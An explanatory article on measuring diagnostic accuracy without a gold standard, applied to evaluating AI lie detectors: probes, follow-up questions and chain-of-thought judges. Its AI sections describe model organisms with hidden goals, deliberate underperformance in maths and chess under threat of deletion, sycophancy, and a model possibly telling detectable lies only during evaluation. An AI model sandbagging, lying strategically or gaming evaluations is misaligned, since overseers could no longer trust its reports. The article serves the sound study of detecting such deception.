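# Evaluating diagnostic tests without a gold standard, and what carries over to AI truth detectors

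## Accuracy without a gold standard: the basic terms

Medical researchers normally measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by giving it to people whose true condition they know from another, error-free procedure, called a gold standard. Many conditions have no such procedure. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the examples of depression, which clinicians diagnose from questions and observation, and infections, where a laboratory culture may not contain the organism or may fail to grow it. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Statisticians and psychologists have developed methods that infer accuracy indirectly, mainly from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests or from whether a measure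 behaves as theory predicts.

AI researchers face a similar problem. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes assert things that they appear to "know" are false, and several groups have built truth detectors, which judge whether a model believes what it says. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires responses that researchers can confidently label as lies or as honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have such examples for strategic deception, where a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

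### Measures of accuracy

The index test is the test under evaluation. It is compared with the reference standard, the best available way of classifying the same people. A gold standard is a reference standard that makes no errors. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction explicitly, though people tend to blur it in everyday usage.

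Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 100 of them have the disease, and the test is right for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the population with the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 90/100 = 0.90. Specificity (Sp) is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 810/900 = 0.90. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table.

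Predictive values are proportions within a row. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 90/180 = 0.50, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 810/820 = 0.988. Half of the positives are wrong, even though the test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, because the healthy outnumber the sick nine to one. As Walter and Irwig note, predictive values can differ between populations while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

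Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted a single objective rating for comparing tests. Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.80 for the test in the table. It equals 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one, which calls the same share of sick and healthy people positive. *Binary diagnostic tests* works through a mammography study with sensitivity 0.866 and specificity 0.968, which gives a J of 0.83. Balanced accuracy, which many AI papers report, is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as J on a different scale, and is 0.90 for the test in the table. Neither measure depends on prevalence, but they don't distinguish false negatives from false positives, so a test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 has the same J as one with the two figures swapped.

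### How an imperfect reference misleads

Suppose researchers use the test in the table as the reference standard to evaluate a new index test that happens to be perfect. The new test calls all 100 sick people positive and all 900 healthy people negative. The researchers cannot see the true columns of the table, only that the reference has classified 180 people as diseased and 820 as healthy.

Among the 180, the new test is positive for the 90 who are sick and negative for the 90 healthy people whom the reference misclassified. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 90/180 = 0.50, and the researchers would conclude that a flawless test misses half of all cases. Among the 820, it is negative for 810 and positive for the 10 sick people whom the reference missed, so its apparent specificity is 810/820 = 0.988.

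These two figures are the predictive values of the reference. A perfect index test agrees with the reference exactly when the reference is correct, so its apparent accuracy cannot exceed the reference's predictive values and changes with prevalence as they do. At 50% prevalence, the same test would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. At 1% prevalence, its apparent sensitivity would drop to about 0.08.

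Errors in the reference can also make a test look more accurate than it is. If a new test reproduced all the reference's results, including the mistakes, its sensitivity and specificity would appear to be 1.00 when both are really 0.90. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the direction of the bias depends on whether the two tests tend to err in the same direction on the same patients.

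When researchers know how often the reference errs, they can undo part of the damage with algebra. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the true number of cases as

(P × Sp + N × Sp − N) / J,

where P and N are the numbers that the reference calls positive and negative, and Sp and J belong to the reference. In the example this is (162 + 738 − 820)/0.80 = 100, the correct figure. The division by J carries a warning: as the reference approaches chance, J approaches 0, and small errors in the inputs produce enormous errors in the answer.

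Such a correction needs error rates established elsewhere. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, who reviewed 209 articles, group the methods largely by the information investigators have. Some have a gold standard for part of the sample, some know their reference's error rates, and some have only several imperfect tests. Those with only imperfect tests may combine them into a composite reference or fit a latent class model, which treats the true condition as an unobserved category and estimates every test's error rates together. Evaluators of truth detectors mostly have only imperfect tests too.

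### Three kinds of truth detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested one established method for building one. It pairs prompts that tell a model to be honest with prompts that tell it to deceive, records the activations at one layer in both conditions, and trains a classifier to separate them. To score a new response, the probe averages its score over the words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 152,980 labelled transcripts. Their most flexible probe reads six layers at once across the whole final exchange between user and model.

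A follow-up-question classifier detects lies from a model's answers to later questions, without access to the model's internals. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, hypothesizing that a model that has just lied will answer those questions differently. They wrote 48 fixed yes/no questions, many unrelated to the suspected lie and some meaningless ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). They asked the model each question separately, resetting the conversation every time, and fed the answers into a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turned them into a probability of lying. The classifier also worked on models and situations outside its training data, which surprised its developers, who did not fully understand why.

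A chain-of-thought judge is a language model that reads what another model wrote. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a model that plans to lie may write the plan there. Cooney and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning and the answer but removed the opening instructions, so that it could not see an instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie. The method depends on the reasoning being legible and faithful to how the model reached its answer, a condition that Hollinsworth and colleagues consider fragile.

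Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone must set a threshold to turn it into a positive or negative result. Papers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor sensitivity at the thresholds that matter in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of the positive cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, can also be low when lies are rare. If a detector caught 56.8% of lies and flagged 2% of honest responses, and one response in a hundred were a lie, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

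### What corresponds to the patient and the disease

In AI truth detection, the patient corresponds to a single response, the disease to the model's belief that the response is false, and the index test to the detector. Prevalence is the share of responses that are lies.

The response has to include the model that gave it and the context in which it did so, because the words alone do not settle the diagnosis. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal. One had it and was lying, and the other did not and was telling the truth, although the transcripts had the same structure. Nor is a lie the same as a false statement. A model that repeats an error from its training data in good faith is healthy in the sense used here, and on Hollinsworth and colleagues'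 definition a model that asserts something true while believing it false is not. (Pacchiardi and colleagues count only wrong answers as lies, one of several disagreements over the word.)

This is why a reference standard is so hard to come by. Anyone can check whether Berlin is the capital of Spain, but nobody can read off directly whether the model believes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence of belief: the context plainly states the fact, the model gives a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie, or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. Each can fail:

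- A model may treat the context as fiction. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, which suggests that it was writing a story and had no intention of misleading anyone.
- A prompt may change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to talk it out of the idea. Comparing its answers with those it gave in a neutral setting would label as a lie what may have been a sincere mistake.
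- Training may not instil the belief that researchers intended. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have picked up a reflex with no belief behind it.

Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity, since proving that a model believes something contrary to what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can expose. The cases with the most certain labels, where the transcript contradicts the model, are also those that an attentive reader could catch without a detector, and a detector's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

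In the results so far, measured accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms and kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. On these responses, median balanced accuracy was 0.52 and 0.65 for two probes and 0.50 for the follow-up-question classifier. The corresponding figures were 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers had only prompted models to lie. The chain-of-thought judge reached 0.82, but the researchers attribute part of its score to its use of the same kind of evidence that had produced the labels.

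Hollinsworth and colleagues have since done much better with their larger probes, which achieved AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight organisms (seven of the eight came from the earlier project). Comparing how readily each organism would admit or deny having lied worked about as well. On an organism trained to underperform at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. The probe may have failed, but Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the explanation that the organism did not believe, in that context, that it had the hidden goal. They note that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation seems plausible, but it amounts to trusting the index test over the reference standard, and disagreement between the two cannot by itself show which one is wrong.

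### Assumptions in place of a gold standard

Methods that work without a gold standard make up for the missing information with assumptions. Five matter most here.

1. Two real classes exist. A person either has the infection or does not, but depression comes in degrees, and a model's belief may too. Smith and colleagues suggest that there may sometimes be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a model holds.
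2. The tests beat chance. *Binary diagnostic tests* observes that a test with negative J becomes useful if one swaps its positive and negative results. That remedy requires knowing that J is negative, and agreement among tests cannot reveal which of two groups is the sick one.
3. Accuracy is constant across populations. Walter and Irwig warn that the error rates of mammography may change with age, because breast tissue does. The gap between prompted and trained lying in Cooney and colleagues' results looks like a large failure of the same kind.
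4. Errors are conditionally independent. Among the truly sick, one test's mistake should make another's no more likely, and the same should hold among the healthy. Two probes with similar training data might well misjudge the same responses.
5. The class that the tests pick out is the intended one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined eight earlier probes and found that some which their developers had presented as detecting deception had in effect learned from examples of lying, which need not involve any intent to deceive.

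A capable model might also resist being tested, a difficulty that most medical tests do not face. Walter and Irwig list deliberate misstatement by patients among the sources of error, but a tumour does not change its appearance in response to being examined. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could recognise an evaluation of lie detectors and tell easily detectable lies during it, keeping subtler lies for actual use. They know of no direct study of this, and they did not train their own model organisms to evade the detectors.

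## Reference standards assembled from imperfect tests

Researchers without a gold standard often start from a reference standard they know is imperfect and try to improve it. They can correct for its errors algebraically, retest the people on whom it disagrees with the new test, combine several tests under a fixed rule, or ask a panel of experts to decide each case. The labels in AI lie-detection datasets come from similar procedures and can be wrong in similar ways.

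### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose researchers know a test's sensitivity and specificity from earlier studies and want to find out how common the disease is in a new population. If the true prevalence is π, the share of people who test positive will be

Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π),

which is the sick people whom the test catches plus the healthy people whom it wrongly flags. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

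π = (share testing positive + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 18% tested positive on a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, so the estimated prevalence is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.10, which is correct. Sherwin's formula for the number of cases is the same equation multiplied by the number of people. In *Of gastro and the gold standard*, Fisman, Greer and colleagues (2009) used an equation of this form to work out how many specimens from a stomach-bug outbreak could contain norovirus after a run of negative tests. They note that it gives plausible values only if the share testing positive lies between 1 − Sp and Se. If 5% of the 1,000 people had tested positive, the estimated prevalence would have been −6%, which would suggest that the sample was unlucky or the error rates were wrong.

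Staquet and colleagues devised a similar correction for the accuracy of an index test. Let N be the number of people and R the number whom the reference calls positive. The index test calls I₊ people positive, of whom the reference calls b negative, and it calls I₋ people negative, of whom the reference calls c positive. With Se and Sp belonging to the reference, the index test has

sensitivity = (I₊ × Sp − b) / (R − N × (1 − Sp))

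specificity = (I₋ × Se − c) / (N × Se − R).

In the sensitivity formula, the denominator is the true number of cases multiplied by the reference's J. The numerator is the number of those cases that the index test caught, multiplied by the same J, so J cancels. For the perfect index test that appeared to miss half of all cases, the formulas correctly give a sensitivity of (90 − 10)/(180 − 100) = 1.00 and a specificity of (810 − 90)/(900 − 180) = 1.00.

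The correction depends on accurate error rates for the reference. If the researchers believed the reference's specificity was 0.92 when it was really 0.90, they would calculate a sensitivity of 0.82 for the same flawless test. The formulas also assume that the two tests err independently within each true class. *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) suggests that MRI and CT scans could satisfy this assumption, because one relies on magnetism and the other on how far tissue blocks radiation. Two tests that detect the same biological component probably would not. If the index test copied every result of the reference, the formula would return a sensitivity of 2.03. That value is impossible, so it would reveal the problem, but a weaker dependence can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

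### Retesting only the disagreements

Laboratories used to diagnose chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, by growing the bacterium in cell culture. Culture rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Newer tests amplify the bacterium's DNA and can find infections that culture misses, but when culture is the reference standard, each of those counts as a false positive. Investigators tried to correct this with discrepant analysis. They used another test, called a resolver, to retest the specimens on which the two methods disagreed, and changed the culture result wherever the resolver contradicted it.

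Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity were too high, and would be even with a perfect resolver. A worked example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows why. Of 220 people, 51 have the condition. The new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of them, with 40 positive and 171 negative on both. A perfect resolver then retests the other nine. It finds the condition in all five people who were positive only on the new test and in one of the four who were positive only on the comparison test.

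| Basis of the calculation | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| True condition | 44/51 = 86.3% | 168/169 = 99.4% |
| Comparison test, unrevised | 40/44 = 90.9% | 171/176 = 97.2% |
| Comparison test, revised after retesting | 45/46 = 97.8% | 174/174 = 100% |

The resolver was correct for everyone it tested, so the error comes from the 211 people whom nobody retested. Six of the 171 people who tested negative on both tests have the condition, and one of the 40 who tested positive on both does not. The revised table counts the new test's wrong results for these seven people as correct.

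Retesting only the people on whom two tests disagree can raise the apparent agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent result. In this example, a coin would reclassify four or five of the nine disputed people in the new test's favour, raising overall agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. Many chlamydia studies were more one-sided. *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* (Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues, 2001) reports that they sought confirmation only for people who were positive on the new test and negative on culture, so every change helped the new test.

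Defenders of the method claimed that its estimates of specificity were usually less biased than those from culture alone, but Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (1999). The FDA's example supports the defenders on specificity, since retesting brings the estimate to within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, compared with about 2 points without it. But retesting also leaves the estimate of sensitivity almost 12 points too high, compared with about 5 points without it. Investigators also cannot tell from their own data how much of an improvement is real. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, for example, retesting raised a new test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and its positive predictive value from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that gain may well be real, but nobody checked the specimens on which the tests had agreed.

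The FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution". It accepts a modified design in which a true reference standard checks all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. If investigators retested a random third of the 171 double negatives, they would find two infections on average, and could infer that there were about six in all. It is less clear whether the design works with an imperfect resolver, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think this needs more research.

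### Combining tests under a fixed rule

A composite reference standard avoids selective retesting by giving everyone the same tests and combining the results under a rule chosen in advance. An "any positive" rule counts a person as diseased if at least one test is positive, and an "all positive" rule requires every test to be positive. The choice matters a great deal. If k tests err independently, each with the same sensitivity and specificity, the "any positive" composite has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − Se)^k, because it misses a case only if all k tests do. Its specificity is Sp^k, because every test must be negative to clear a healthy person. For tests with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives:

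| Tests combined | "Any positive": Se | "Any positive": Sp | "All positive": Se | "All positive": Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.903 | 0.640 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.512 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.328 | 1.000 |

Adding tests can therefore make a reference standard worse. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect new test would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.64 against a single test, 0.44 against an "any positive" composite of three tests, and 0.33 against a composite of five. Most of the people the larger composites classify as diseased are healthy and had one false positive.

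According to Umemneku Chikere, Tang and colleagues proposed using both rules. Investigators estimate the new test's sensitivity among people positive on every reference test, nearly all of whom are sick, and its specificity among people negative on every one, nearly all of whom are healthy. But people with unanimous results are probably the easiest to diagnose, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

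A composite should also exclude the index test. Incorporation bias arises when the index test, or something close to it, helps to define the reference standard. Fisman and colleagues evaluated three norovirus tests on 189 specimens against a composite of the same three tests. They counted a specimen as positive if electron microscopy was positive, or if PCR and an immunoassay were both positive. Electron microscopy's specificity was necessarily 100%, because the rule counted every microscopy-positive specimen as a true case. Microscopy may really be that specific, but this comparison could not have shown otherwise. The immunoassay's sensitivity was 97% against the composite, compared with 86% in a latent class model of the same data.

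*Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, includes a 2014 comparison of four chlamydia tests by Chernesky and colleagues. They counted a patient as infected if at least two of the four tests were positive on any type of specimen, so each test's results helped determine the standard used to judge its accuracy.

Another fault, differential verification, occurs when some people undergo one reference standard and others undergo a different one. It does most harm when the index test's result determines which standard each person gets. Suppose a scan detects 80 of 100 tumours. Patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, which confirms all 80. Those with a negative scan are only followed up, which reveals 10 of the remaining 20. The scan's apparent sensitivity is 80/90, or 89%, instead of the true 80%. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, writing for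 emergency physicians, treat incorporation and differential verification as two of five main categories of bias in studies of test accuracy.

### Asking a panel of experts

A panel of experts can weigh evidence that no simple rule could combine, such as a patient's history, scans and later progress. Some panels decide each case, while others write criteria for someone else to apply. The FDA allows a panel to construct a reference standard by setting clinical criteria, and recommends that the panel set them without using the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects specimens. A panel that sees the new test's result when making a diagnosis introduces incorporation bias, even if no written rule gives that result any weight.

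A panel's verdict also tends to look more certain than it is. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If two of them defer to the third, the vote is right only 80% of the time, even though it is now unanimous. Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes even if none of them defers to another. There seems to be little research on how large these effects are. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list one methodological article on panels, compared with about thirty on latent class models.

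When investigators cannot construct a credible reference standard, the FDA recommends that they report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the new terms refer only to agreement, and two tests can agree when both are wrong.

### How AI researchers label lies

In a study of honesty and lie detection, Anthropic separated lies from mistakes partly by showing that the model answered truthfully once the pressure to lie was gone. It also cited the success of its honesty techniques as evidence that the model had known the truth. The study was evaluating those same techniques, so this looks like a mild case of incorporation bias.

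Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, assembled labels in several stages. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, using lies that the models produced themselves. The basic procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model a question in a neutral context and record its answer as its belief.
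2. Ask again under pressure, for instance with the model playing a publicist for the family in question, and treat a contradictory answer as a candidate lie. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" tests whether the model persists.
3. Give the candidates to GPT-5, along with complete information about the correct answer, so that it can remove borderline cases.

About 25% of labels changed after GPT-5's review.

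Some settings required other evidence. In a chess setting, the researchers told the model that it would be shut down and its weights deleted if its rating exceeded a limit, and they looked for deliberately weak moves. In another, they used examples to teach the model that a star marks the right answer, then starred a wrong answer. If the model chose that answer and gave a plausible justification that did not mention the star, they counted the explanation as a lie.

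The largest revisions came in sycophancy and self-sycophancy, the two settings where the original evidence was weakest. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user against its own stated belief, and self-sycophantic when it judges a message differently if the researchers present the message as its own. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled sycophancy by whether the answer changed. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and this rule counted every random change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. For self-sycophancy, 46% of labels proved unstable under GPT-5's review. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

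### Whether the review repeats the flaw of discrepant analysis

The study is unclear about which cases GPT-5 reviewed. In the main text, GPT-5 analyses "these candidates", which implies that it was never given the responses that had already passed as honest. But in an appendix, GPT-5 is given "each transcript", and another passage describes its labels as a replacement for the original ones.

On either reading, Hopkins and colleagues avoided the central flaw of discrepant analysis. In the chlamydia studies, the new test's results determined which specimens were retested. Here, the selection of cases for review did not depend on the detectors under evaluation, so the review did not automatically turn their errors into successes.

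If GPT-5 saw only the candidates, though, the procedure shares the other half of the flaw, because it assumes that the unreviewed cases are correct. Imagine 1,000 responses, of which 300 are lies. The contradiction check finds 240 of the lies and wrongly flags 100 honest responses. A perfect judge removes those 100, but 60 lies remain among the 760 responses labelled honest. A perfect detector would flag those 60 and appear to have a specificity of 92% instead of 100%. A detector that flagged only the 240 lies found by the check would appear perfect, although its true sensitivity would be only 80%. This could easily happen if the missed lies are ones that a model tells consistently, under neutral questions as well as under pressure, because they leave no contradiction for the check to find.

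If GPT-5 instead reviewed every transcript, this problem largely disappears, and the labels are as good as GPT-5's judgement. There is little evidence on how good that judgement is. Hopkins and colleagues compared five candidate judges with one human annotator on ten examples in each of six categories and five examples in a seventh. GPT-5 agreed with the human on all ten sycophancy cases, eight of the ten factual lies and six of the ten game transcripts. They report no comparison for self-sycophancy, where the labels were least stable.

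Agreement in eight out of ten cases is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. At the bottom of that range, the judge would be guessing, and an algebraic correction for its errors would require dividing by roughly zero. A majority vote of all five judges matched the human no more often than GPT-5 did in any category. On game transcripts, each judge agreed with the majority at least 95% of the time, but the majority agreed with the human only 60% of the time. The samples behind the two figures may differ, and the human may have been wrong in some cases, but the judges seem to have made the same mistakes.

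Judges may make the same mistakes for the same reason. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, describes it as a strength that the judge can use its own knowledge as a proxy for what the suspect model knows. Several well-informed judges that relied on this proxy would all mistake a model's ignorance for lying.

### What the labels imply about the detectors

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models on their labels to detect whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the lie types, with about 5,000 examples for each, and tested on equal numbers of lies and honest responses. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. More varied training data did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

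The AUROC of 0.95 is surprisingly high if the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score only 0.90. A score of 0.95 implies at most 5% random error, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's record against the human. The most likely explanation is that the detectors learned regularities in the labels, including any systematic errors. Hopkins and colleagues themselves think the detectors learned surface features of each setting. In their printed chess example, only the lie comes with a threat of deletion in the prompt, so a detector could do well on such pairs without using the answer.

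The drop on new lie types has at least two possible causes. Detectors trained on a model's false denials that it could read pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model again understates its ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. This fits the surface-feature explanation. But the settings also had different reference standards: a contradicted belief in one, a weak chess move in another, and an unmentioned star in a third. This resembles differential verification, and some of the drop may come from a change in what was labeled a lie. GPT-5 applied the same written criteria in every setting, which should have reduced the problem. However, its instructions told it not to infer intent, so they could not isolate strategic deception.

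Larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B achieved AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues simply asked it whether there had been a lie. A capable model can evidently reproduce the labels from the transcripts, but the labels could still be wrong. One of the prompts gave the model essentially the same definitions and instructions as GPT-5 had received, without the additional information about the correct answer. This is close to incorporation, because the index test and the reference standard were then two language models applying essentially the same rules. A fairer test would use labels that don't depend on a language model's judgment, such as those that follow from a model organism's training.

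## Latent class models: error rates from agreement among three tests

A latent class model estimates the error rates of tests without labels. Investigators give several imperfect tests to the same people, count how often each combination of results occurs, and work out which error rates would produce those counts. With three tests and a few assumptions, there is essentially one answer, and a calculator is enough to find it.

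### The two-class model

The model assumes that every person belongs to one of two classes, diseased or healthy, and that the tests err independently within each class. Three tests with two possible results each produce eight patterns. Independent errors mean that the separate probabilities multiply, so the probability that a person tests positive on tests 1 and 2 but negative on test 3 is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃.

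The first product covers diseased people whom the first two tests catch and the third misses. The second covers healthy people whom the first two tests wrongly flag and the third clears.

Suppose 10,000 people take three tests for a disease that 20% of them have. The sensitivities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the specificities are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85. The model then gives these frequencies:

| Tests 1, 2, 3 | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
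|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1,008 | 6 | 1,014 |
| + + − | 432 | 34 | 466 |
| + − + | 252 | 114 | 366 |
| + − − | 108 | 646 | 754 |
| − + + | 112 | 54 | 166 |
| − + − | 48 | 306 | 354 |
| − − + | 28 | 1,026 | 1,054 |
| − − − | 12 | 5,814 | 5,826 |

Investigators see only the last column. They need to estimate seven unknowns from it: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. The column has eight numbers, but they must add up to 10,000, so only seven are free to vary.

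### Why one or two tests are not enough

Walter and Irwig give the same count for other numbers of tests:

| Number of tests | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

A single test gives one number, the share of people who test positive. If that share is 26%, the test could be perfect and the prevalence 26%, or the prevalence could be zero and the test's specificity 74%.

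Two tests supply three numbers for five unknowns. In the example, tests 1 and 2 are both positive for 1,480 people and both negative for 6,880. Another 1,120 people are positive only on test 1, and 520 only on test 2. Each row below reproduces those four counts exactly:

| Prevalence | Test 1: Se | Test 1: Sp | Test 2: Se | Test 2: Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
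| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row shows the true values, and the last shows the values if test 2 is treated as a gold standard. Testing more patients would not help investigators choose between the rows. They could instead assume values for some of the error rates, or give the same two tests in a second population with a different prevalence, provided the tests are equally accurate in both populations.

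### Solving for the error rates

With three tests, the solution starts from the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly the two tests agree. If a positive result is scored as 1 and a negative result as 0, the covariance is the share of people positive on both tests minus the product of the shares positive on each. For tests 1 and 2, it is 0.148 − 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.096. It would be zero if the two results were unrelated.

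Within each class the tests err independently, so they have no covariance there. The covariance in the whole population must therefore come from mixing the two classes, because diseased people tend to be positive on both tests and healthy people on neither. To see how large it should be, let D be 1 for a diseased person and 0 for a healthy one. The result of test i is then

(1 − Spᵢ) + Jᵢ × D + error.

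A healthy person has a probability 1 − Spᵢ of testing positive, and having the disease raises this by Jᵢ. The error term averages zero in each class and is unrelated to the other tests' errors, so it drops out of the covariance. What remains is the variance of D, which is π(1 − π), multiplied by the two values of J:

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ.

The three pairs of tests give three equations, but there are four unknowns, π and three values of J. The fourth equation comes from the third central moment, T. This is the average, over all the people, of the product of the three results after subtracting each test's mean. By the same reasoning,

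T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, derive equivalent formulas for machine-learning classifiers. Investigators can calculate T from the observed frequencies as

p₁₂₃ − p₁p₂₃ − p₂p₁₃ − p₃p₁₂ + 2p₁p₂p₃,

where p₁ is the share positive on test 1, p₁₂ the share positive on tests 1 and 2, and so on. In the example, the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.096, c₁₃ = 0.0704 and c₂₃ = 0.066, and T is 0.03168. The rest is algebra:

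1. **Prevalence.** Divide T by the square root of c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃. The values of J cancel, which leaves V = (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)). Here V = 0.03168/0.02112 = 1.5. Squaring and rearranging gives π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²) = 0.16, so π is either 0.20 or 0.80. If the tests beat chance, a positive V means that fewer than half the people are diseased, so π = 0.20.
2. **Youden's J.** For test 1, J² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / (c₂₃ × π(1 − π)) = 0.1024/0.16 = 0.64, so J₁ = 0.80. The corresponding calculations give J₂ = 0.75 and J₃ = 0.55.
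3. **Sensitivity and specificity.** Sensitivity is the share testing positive plus (1 − π)J, and specificity is the share testing negative plus πJ. For test 1 these are 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.90 and 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.90. Tests 2 and 3 give 0.80 and 0.95, and 0.70 and 0.85.

These are the values that generated the table. Tests 1 and 3 are each positive for 26% of people, but the calculation gives them different error rates because test 1 has a larger covariance with test 2 than test 3 does.

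Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the same solution for medical tests. They found it intriguing that the prevalence depends only on V, and not directly on how many people test positive, and had no intuitive explanation for this. The derivation above suggests one, because V is the skewness of D, a standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 when the classes are equal in size and grows as the diseased class shrinks. The skewness of D can be calculated from the agreement among the tests, and because D has only two values, its skewness determines the proportion of people in each class.

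Investigators can rank the tests by J using only the covariances, without knowing the prevalence, because J₁/J₂ = c₁₃/c₂₃. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends this ranking to any number of classifiers. If investigators know the prevalence from another source, they can also find the sensitivities and specificities without T.

### Results from real samples

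In a real sample the frequencies differ from their true values by chance. Investigators usually use a computer to find the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed counts most probable. They often use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating people's classes and re-estimating the error rates. Pepe and Janes show that, for three tests, the formulas give the same estimates.

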